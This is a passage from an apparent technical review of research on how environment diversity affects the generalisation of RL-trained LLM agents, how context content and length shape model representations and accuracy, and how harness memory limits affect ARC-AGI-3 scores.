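The world-model theorems leave open whether varied training makes an agent competent, and much of the early evidence on this comes from video games.

An agent that replays the same few levels can learn which buttons to press and when, without learning to play the game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which software generates every level, including the layout, the look of the objects, and where and when things appear. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps of play, then tested them on new levels.

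In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, even though the agent saw each one less often. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others. In contrast, the regression models of Raventós and colleagues became slightly less accurate on their training tasks as the number of those tasks grew.

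In another test, agents always started at level one and had to finish each level to reach the next. They became good at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels then came in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A new Procgen level keeps the game's controls and physics, while DeepMind's XLand project, which began in 2021, generated whole games. Software varied the terrain, the objects and the players' goals in a simulated 3D world. One game might require a player to stand near a yellow sphere, and another to stay out of an opponent's sight. Agents trained on a very large range of these games could often make progress in games they had never played. A 2023 version also varied what happened when objects touched.

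### Four kinds of variety

Researchers use "diversity" for several different things. Suppose an agent trains in a simulated kitchen, where it types commands such as "open fridge". A developer could add variety in any of these ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface appearance | The kitchen walls are blue |
| Task | The agent has to chill a tomato instead of slicing an apple |
| Interface | The agent clicks on a floor plan instead of typing commands |
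| Underlying rules | The fridge opens only when the oven is off |

The categories can overlap. A new Procgen level looks different and also sets a different problem, because the route to the goal has changed.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules: the possible states, the available actions and their effects, and what the agent observes and receives as feedback. By this definition, a new goal in the same kitchen is a new task in the same environment. New content, such as a different catalogue in a simulated shop, also leaves the basic rules unchanged. A new interface or a lock on the kitchen fridge changes those rules and so creates a new environment.

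They also propose a way to measure how much two environments, *E* and *E*′, differ from the agent's point of view:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi}\, D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of *H* steps of observations, actions and feedback, and *D* is any measure of how different two probability distributions are. The formula uses the policy π that makes this difference largest. An agent that tries the fridge door with the oven on would notice the new lock, but one that never touches the fridge would not.

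If the distance is zero, the two environments are the same for the agent, however much their code differs. A positive distance doesn't show whether the environments differ in their rules or only in their appearance, because a coat of blue paint also changes the agent's observations.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the three- and seven-billion-weight versions of the language model Qwen2.5 in five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop. In SearchQA, the agent answers quiz questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it follows simple instructions in a grid world.

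Within a single environment, reinforcement learning transferred well between tasks. After the larger model had trained on WebShop's easy tasks alone, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Transfer to other environments was much weaker:

| Larger model trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |
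| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the larger model gained 3.44 points in environments it had not trained in, and the smaller one gained 3.32.

Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, probably because both environments involve searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted an entire shopping request into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item.

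Training on BabyAI, however, cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation.

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, and tested it in the remaining three. Training in any second environment further improved the TextCraft scores of models that started with WebShop, but it made models that started with TextCraft worse at ALFWorld. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.63 points higher than training in the reverse order. The models trained in two environments also trained for longer than those trained in one, so the improvements may not come from variety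 alone.

Xi and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of all five environments, and it did well in each. They describe multi-environment training as a substantial help to generalisation, but they tested this model only in the environments it had trained in. Its results show that a model can learn five environments together, but they don't show how well it would do in a new one.

### Which environments do least damage elsewhere

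Training environments are expensive to build, so developers want to know which ones are worth building. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well a model trained in it does in other environments. They used the version of Llama-3.1 with eight billion weights and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, the simulated science laboratory SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

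The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting models. One had a short run of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had a warm-up, in which it learned to imitate expert attempts in SciWorld and a model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. Each then trained in one environment at a time. The table gives the success rates of the warmed-up model, in per cent:

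| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Training in any one environment made the model worse in all the others, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. Part of the reason may be that the warm-up had already trained this model in three of the four environments, so it had more to forget. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model without the warm-up had never been trained in ALFWorld, and its success rate there still fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after training in WebShop.

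Training in SciWorld or Sokoban did the least damage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to state richness, meaning how much information the agent has to read at each step, and planning complexity. They estimate state richness by counting characters and planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt. Realism mattered less, since the model kept more of its SciWorld ability after training in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than after training in ALFWorld, whose chores are much more like SciWorld's experiments.

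The model may forget more when it learns more. To check, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there was 68.4 points, compared with 60.6 for the model trained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban model still did better in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but no longer did in SciWorld (9.7% against 10.0%).

Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. Their measure of planning is also crude. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, so it partly measures how often the model fails. ALFWorld and Sokoban also score almost the same on it, at 42.0 and 44.0 steps.

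### Irrelevant details, warm-up and step-by-step thinking

Liu and colleagues gave the agent more to read, which was easier than making a task need more planning without changing the task itself. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as "the wall is painted blue", to the description of the state. Robotics researchers have long done something similar by varying textures and lighting in simulators so that robots trained there will also work in the real world.

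This kind of randomisation improved success in 11 of 15 tests in other environments, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. The warmed-up model succeeded on 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks after training in WebShop with the added text, compared with 17.0% after training without it. Many of the other gains were much smaller, and the success of the model without the warm-up fell slightly in Sokoban.

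Liu and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better transfer. However, the added text was varied as well as long, and a model might benefit from learning that some details change without mattering. Adding the same long paragraph every time would help separate the effect of length from the effect of variety. Liu and colleagues also suggest putting a monitor in the ALFWorld house that displays a random WebShop page, but a model trained that way would already have read WebShop pages before being tested on WebShop.

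The warm-up reduced the loss of performance in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% for the model without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with it. The warm-up had not included Sokoban, and the warmed-up model lost more performance there. After training in WebShop, its Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues compare the warm-up to mid-training and recommend a broad mixture when developers do not know where they will use the model.

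They also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action with agents that acted immediately. In the training environment, reasoning sometimes made no difference or hurt slightly. In ALFWorld, the model without the warm-up reached 77.0% when it acted immediately and 73.0% when it reasoned first. The difference was often much larger in other environments. After training in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

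The agents trained without thinking were also tested without it, so some of the drop may come from the lack of reasoning during the test rather than from anything they failed to learn in training. Testing each model with and without thinking would show how much. But after training in WebShop, both starting models did better in Sokoban without thinking.

### New tasks under familiar rules

Transfer is easier when only the task changes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on four kinds of ALFWorld chore: moving an object, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and heating one. They tested it on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. The house, commands and physics stayed the same.

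One study compared ordinary reinforcement learning with LaMer, its version of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn from its own attempts. In ordinary training, every attempt at a task is independent. In LaMer, the agent has up to three attempts in a row. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and reads these notes before trying again. Any improvement from one attempt to the next is therefore in-context learning.

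LaMer also gives an attempt credit for what happens later. Leaving out the discounting of individual steps, the value of attempt *n* is

$$G_n = g_n + \gamma\, g_{n+1} + \gamma^2 g_{n+2} + \cdots$$

where $g_n$ is the score of that attempt and γ is 0.6 by default. Suppose an agent fails twice and then succeeds, for a score of 1. The first attempt is worth 0.36 and the second 0.6, so training can reward an agent for looking in every cupboard even when it runs out of time to finish the chore.

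| Method | Cooling an object | Moving two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with no extra training | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary training on four chores added about 15 percentage points on each of the two new ones, and LaMer added considerably more. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update, although LaMer took about twice as long to train. Both also trained on the same chores, so LaMer's advantage comes from the training method, not from more variety.

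Jiang and colleagues' results on the puzzle game MineSweeper suggest that this advantage comes from making better use of what the agent learns in earlier attempts. LaMer succeeded 44.1% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary method. With three attempts, LaMer reached 74.4% and the ordinary method only 55.1%. This ability should be useful in an unfamiliar environment, provided that early failures there are acceptable.

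Mehta (2026) trained a larger model, GLM 4.6, in a single detailed environment called Corecraft, which simulates a company's customer support work, with tasks and marking criteria written by experts. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate on held-out tasks in the same environment rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also gained 4.5 points on part of BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, and 7.4 points on the retail section of τ²-Bench, which tests customer service agents.

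Mehta attributes the gains on outside tests to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. Surge AI, which made Corecraft, sells training environments and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The gains are evidence of some transfer, but both tests involve skills that a support agent uses all the time. Testing whether realism was responsible would require comparing Corecraft with a less realistic version.

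### More environments or better ones

Zhang and colleagues argue for many more environments with different rules. If developers keep adding tasks to one environment, training improves the model's average performance in that environment. To improve average performance across environments, they say, training has to sample environments too:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[V_\pi(E)\big]$$

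Here $V_\pi(E)$ is policy π's average performance across the tasks in environment *E*, and *p*(*E*) is the distribution of environments. The full version also trains how the agent updates its memory or weights as it gains experience.

The formula is hard to dispute as a description of what training rewards, but it covers only environments drawn from the distribution *p*(*E*). A real company's software may be unlike anything an environment generator produces. Zhang and colleagues present an argument and do not test it with a training experiment. They concede that careful work by experts is often the fastest way to a good environment, and that an agent that will work only under one stable set of rules may need only more tasks.

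Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project to train agents that operate computers, started from the opposite hypothesis, that improving existing environments helps more than adding new ones. The team built ten working imitations of applications such as email, banking and health records. In these imitations, a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars, and software checks the database to see whether the agent did what it claims. Two more environments each train a single skill, either choosing dates or filtering search results. The team used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to teach a model with nine billion weights to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts at the tasks.

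To test the value of depth, the team built a shallow and a deep environment for each of two real websites. Tasks in the shallow version were short and self-contained, while in the deep version early actions affected which options came later. The models then did tasks on the live sites:

| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environment | 75.0% | 48.0% |
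| Deep environment | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The result supports the case for depth, but the test was small. The improvement on Hugging Face amounts to about six of the 37 tasks.

Microsoft also found that adding environments helped more than adding example attempts in the same ones. When the team kept the environments fixed and raised the number of attempts from 6,400 to 20,000, success on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%), and success on Online-Mind2Web, another such test, fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When the team added environments instead, performance on its own tests kept rising, and WebVoyager scores were highest with the full set. The Procgen agents likewise needed more levels, not just more play on the old ones.

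A larger set of training environments helps partly because it covers more of what the test contains. Adding an imitation of a code-hosting site raised success on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%, while the overall WebVoyager score rose only from 50.9% to 52.9%. A developer who knows where an agent will work may therefore gain more from one close imitation than from several unrelated environments.

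The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since a hundred environments in which actions have no lasting consequences would also lack the variety of rules that Zhang and colleagues want. The options are hard to compare directly because researchers lack good measures. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but research on measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity is still thin. Counting environments doesn't show how varied they are, because twelve environments could have different rules or share the same rules and differ only in colour scheme.

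### Which kinds of variety the experiments tested

The experiments varied different things, either among the training environments or between training and testing:

| Experiment | What varied |
|---|---|
| Procgen levels (Cobbe and colleagues) | Appearance and tasks |
| XLand games | Appearance and tasks, later also rules |
| Five text environments (Xi and colleagues) | All four together |
| Four text environments (Liu and colleagues) | All four together |
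| Irrelevant text (Liu and colleagues) | Appearance |
| New chores in ALFWorld (Jiang and colleagues) | Tasks |
| Held-out support tasks (Mehta) | Tasks |
| Deep and shallow environments (Microsoft) | Tasks and the rules that connect their steps |
| Date pickers (Microsoft) | Appearance and interface |

The clearest evidence about interfaces comes from the date pickers. Microsoft's team trained a model on six kinds of controls for choosing a date, in settings from insurance to scheduling, then tested it on ten new kinds, including scroll wheels and calendars divided into fiscal quarters. Its success rate rose from 34.0% to 54.0% on the new kinds and from 60.0% to 82.6% on the kinds it had practised. The improvement was almost as large on the new kinds, so the model had learned something about choosing dates that did not depend on a particular layout.

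None of the experiments with language models varied the rules alone. When a model trained in WebShop fails in ALFWorld, the words, goals, commands and consequences are all new, so we cannot tell from its score which of them caused the failure. These experiments therefore do not directly test the central claim of Zhang and colleagues, that agents need practice with different rules.

Such a test could use the simulated kitchen. The descriptions, commands and chores would stay the same, but each kitchen would have different rules. For example, a fridge might open only when the oven is off, or a tap might run only after a cupboard is shut. Researchers could train agents on one, ten or a hundred sets of rules, with the same total number of attempts, and then test them on new sets. The agents would probably need several tries in each kitchen, as in LaMer, because an agent cannot tell from the description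 whether the fridge will open and has to try the door.

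## How the content and length of the context change what a model does

An agent that fails to open a fridge, then turns off the oven before trying again, has learned a rule from its context. A model can therefore learn more from a longer context, but it also has to deal with more irrelevant text. Experiments have measured the first effect mostly by looking inside the network and the second by counting mistakes.

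### A grid that exists only in the context

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether context can change a model's representations, using an arrangement of words that the model could not have learned in training. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Software then walked across the grid, each time moving to a random word directly above, below, left or right. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 was given the words along the walk, but not the grid. Any neighbour of the last word is a valid prediction for the next one.

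They averaged the network's activity for each word over its recent appearances, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid, clearly so after 1,400 words. The early layers still reflected the words' usual meanings. In a version with a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26, as they were on the ring.

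They also measured Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar representations. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\text{neighbours}} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activity for word *i*. Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" stand in a row, and the network represents each word by a single number. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 41/42, or about 0.98. If they are 0, 1 and 2, it is 2/6, or about 0.33. Without the division, a network could lower its energy just by shrinking all its numbers.

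The energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise sharply. Park and colleagues found that the length at which this rise begins follows a power law in the size of the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reproduced the task with a four-by-four grid, and the model reached about 90% accuracy after roughly 1,000 words.

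The bend may occur because a walk reveals the grid's links one at a time. Early on, the known links form separate clusters, and at some point most of the clusters join up. Park and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it a loose analogy because their grids are small.

A model can learn a new structure from its context while keeping an old one. Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle, so Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a different ring. The usual order from Monday to Sunday still dominated the two main directions of the model's representations, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

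### Copying pairs of words

A model could solve this task without a map. Each word in a random walk is a neighbour of the word before it, so if "sand" followed "apple" earlier, "sand" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears. Transformers have a well-known mechanism for this copying, called the induction circuit. It works like the general circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in their small networks. Attention in a language model is divided among many units called heads, and the induction circuit uses two kinds. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads look up what followed the current word earlier.

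Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy did not rise as it would if the model were copying. Their calculation assumes that a model copies perfectly after a word has appeared once or twice. On a grid of 25 words, for example, such a model would be right about 87% of the time after 50 words. But a real circuit may not copy reliably until a pair of words has appeared many times, so the calculation only rules out very fast copying.

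The ICLR Blogposts article tested the idea by disabling attention heads in Llama-3.1, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Grid in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Without its induction heads, the model still represented the grid but predicted poorly, so representing the grid was not enough for good predictions.

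The article also explains where the grid could come from. If previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, then over a long walk each word gets mixed with all its neighbours about equally:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the original representation of word *i* and $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours. A single step of this mixing turned random representations into a clear grid, because it makes nearby words more similar. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so their similarity starts at about 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After mixing, two neighbours in the middle of a large grid have a similarity of 0.4, two diagonally adjacent words have 0.1, and words more than two steps apart still have about 0.

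This explanation is simpler than one in which the model builds a map and consults it, but it doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

### Straighter paths in some tasks

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether context reshapes representations in the same way in other kinds of task. They studied the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 with a different measure, which treats the network's activity as a path from one token to the next and records the angle at each turn. For example, activity that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0) doesn't turn, but if it ends at (1, 1) instead, it turns by 90 degrees. A straight path may make the next token easier to predict, because the model can continue in the same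 direction.

In ordinary stories, paths became straighter in the middle layers, but less so when the words were shuffled. Paths for walks on a six-by-six grid also became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Across five context lengths, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. This is weak evidence that the two are linked, since any two quantities that grow steadily with context length will correlate strongly over five points.

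Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict word pairs it had not read. They assigned four words to each place on a hidden grid, and the walk produced one of them at random. They removed certain pairs from the walk, then tested the model on those pairs. It still favoured words from neighbouring places, which copying exact pairs cannot explain. However, the four words at each place had related meanings, so the model could have used a looser kind of copying. If "dog" and "cat" share a place and the model has read "dog" before "hammer", it could predict "hammer" after "cat" because "cat" is similar to "dog".

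Straightening was inconsistent in few-shot questions, where the model reads some solved examples before a new question. With eight countries and their capitals, the paths through the formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the paths through the answers did not, even though Hosseini and colleagues included only cases the model answered correctly. For riddles, the paths through the answers became less straight after the model had read eight solved riddles.

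Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model learns from context in several ways, only some of which straighten the path its representations follow. This seems likely, although an answer such as "Riga" is too short to give much of a path to measure. They did not alter the paths to see whether predictions changed, so even in stories and grids the straightening might be a side effect rather than a cause of the predictions.

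### Whether the model can use the grid

Park and colleagues altered the representations by shifting the activity for one word along the main directions to match another word's position on the grid. They then checked whether the model predicted neighbours of the second word. When they shifted the activity along two directions, the model's top prediction was such a neighbour 57% of the time, compared with 17% without any change. With three directions, this rose to 68%.

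The shifted activity affects predictions, but this doesn't show that the model uses a map, because moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may just lead the induction circuit to retrieve what followed "sand". In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used contexts that mixed walks from two graphs, and found both structures in the network at once, in perpendicular directions. This is hard to explain by local copying alone. Changing the relevant activity also changed which graph the predictions followed. They think models both infer structure and copy pairs.

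Lepori and colleagues tested whether four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families could use their representation of a grid of words for more than continuing a walk through it. When a model continued a walk, it usually chose a valid word. It did much worse when the same walk was in a user's message and it had to give the next word in its reply, only a few formatting tokens later, even though the representations of the grid were equally good in both cases.

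They then added a puzzle. After the walk, the model read several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on four-by-four grids. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The representations of the words were also less grid-like in the examples than in the walk.

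Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can decode them but the model does not use them for the task. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. Both models did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini solved the puzzle almost perfectly when it was given the coordinates. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that a structure can be present in the context, and in an open model's internal activity, without the model being able to use it for a new purpose.

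### Perfect recall and worse answers

Long documents raise a similar problem. Developers often test long contexts by hiding a fact in a large amount of text and asking for it, on the assumption that a model which can find a fact can also use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested that assumption with four kinds of problem:

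- adding three of 50 listed variables
- school mathematics (GSM8K)
- multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU)
- short programming tasks (HumanEval)

In one experiment, researchers split each problem into its evidence and its question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1 recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without them, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Poor retrieval is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, although the model may have missed some details when solving problems that it recited perfectly in the separate run.

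The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when the whitespace came before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all but the evidence and question remained just as far apart. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

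| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Mistral, another open model, has seven billion weights. Since the models can't read the masked filler, Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

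### How tokens share attention

A different explanation starts from how attention works. For each token it processes, an attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score of the evidence and $s_j$ are the scores of the other tokens. This function, called softmax, gives high scores a much larger share than low ones.

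Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10. Neutral filler tokens score 0, and a rival that looks just like the evidence also scores 10. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026 and $e^0$ is 1, one rival takes as much attention as 22,026 filler tokens:

| Other tokens in the context | Share for the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 0.96 |
| 30,000 filler tokens | 0.42 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and one rival | 0.49 |
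| 1,000 filler tokens and two rivals | 0.33 |

The loss of attention to a token as other tokens accumulate is called attention dilution. Under the formula, it can result from a longer context or from tokens that score about as high as the evidence. Which matters more depends on the gap between the evidence's score and the filler's. If the evidence scored 15, its share would be 0.99 with 30,000 filler tokens, but one other token with the same score would halve that share.

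### Rival facts in the same context

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared the effects of context length and competing content in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The rest of the context was either neutral text, such as random words or a repeated sentence, or similar statements giving codes for randomly chosen nouns.

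Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at least 96% accurate in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the neutral text was replaced with similar statements of the same total length, its accuracy fell to 11–21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more.

In these experiments, the competition that lowered accuracy came almost entirely from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. Codes for other nouns made little difference. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when no statement contradicted the evidence, and between 25% and 52% when at least one did.

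Contradiction makes the results harder to interpret, because nothing in the question indicates which code is the right one. If a context contains two codes for the river, even a perfect reader can only guess. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less probable the correct code becomes. A reader who divides the probability evenly between the original and *k* rivals therefore has a loss of ln(*k* + 1), which can be set beside the results for Qwen2.5 at 2,048 tokens:

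| Rival codes | Measured loss | Loss from an even guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the loss is therefore unavoidable. The rest is a weakness in the model, which often becomes confident in a rival when it should remain undecided.

Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received, *a*\*, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/*a*\* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of context length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5, loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

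These percentages partly reflect the study's design. The trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range too narrow to expect length to explain much, although for two of the models the gap was just as clear between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. More importantly, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in contexts without contradictions, so much of its predictive power comes from distinguishing contexts with rival codes from those without. Liu did not change the attention directly and acknowledges that the evidence is predictive, not causal.

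### Weighing length against competition

Liu's most damaging result for Du and colleagues concerns their controls. In the retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the neutral filler was visible, but only about half the time when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between positions that don't occur in training, so the resulting errors can't be attributed to length alone.

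Whitespace has a similar problem. When Liu added 4,096 tokens of filler to MMLU questions, the accuracy of the same Qwen2.5 model changed as follows:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

A model has probably seen very few pages of pure whitespace in training, so emptiness is not the same as an absence of distraction.

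But the essays also lowered accuracy in the original experiments, and they are ordinary text that, unlike a second code for the river, does not contradict the evidence. So there is still a good case that long, irrelevant text does some harm in reasoning tasks, though it is unclear how much of the harm comes from length and how much from the content of the essays.

The two accounts agree more about whether a model can retrieve facts than about how well it reasons with them. The models that Du and colleagues tested could still recite most problems after thousands of tokens of essays, and the models Liu tested could still find a code among neutral text. Liu did not test reasoning with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may matter there. The obvious next experiment is to give the same models the same reasoning problems with 30,000 tokens of varied neutral text,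 and measure attention to the evidence as well as accuracy.

Neither study shows how well the leading models of 2026 cope. The best models that Du and colleagues tested were considerably more robust than the small open ones. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly, but it lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. Claude's figures are identical for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably wrong. These models are several generations old, and the larger context limits of newer models are not enough to show that those models reason well over everything that fits.

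Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short context containing only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler, so part of the benefit comes from reciting the problem. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about long collections of documents.

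Recitation helps with both length and distraction because it removes both, but the model has to pick out the right text. If the shopkeeper's records give two different takings for the same evening, a model that recites only one may discard the only sign that something is wrong. It would do better to keep both figures, with the dates on which she entered them.

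## How memory and tools change what the same model can do

A model that recites the relevant evidence before starting a new context selects what to carry forward. In a task with hundreds of steps, much of what carries forward depends on the harness, whose code controls which earlier text the model receives. The clearest tests of this use ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, because testers have run the same model weights on it in different harnesses.

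Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the scoring rule for a level:

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\; 1.15\right)$$

Here *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human player took, and *a* is the number the model took. If people need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores 0.25. A model that forgets what a button does and has to try it again therefore loses points even if it eventually wins. The overall score averages across levels and games, with later levels counting for more, so a score of 40% does not mean the model solved 40% of the games.

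### What the harness keeps

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness limited what the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol could remember. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A board has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 boards, even at one character per cell.

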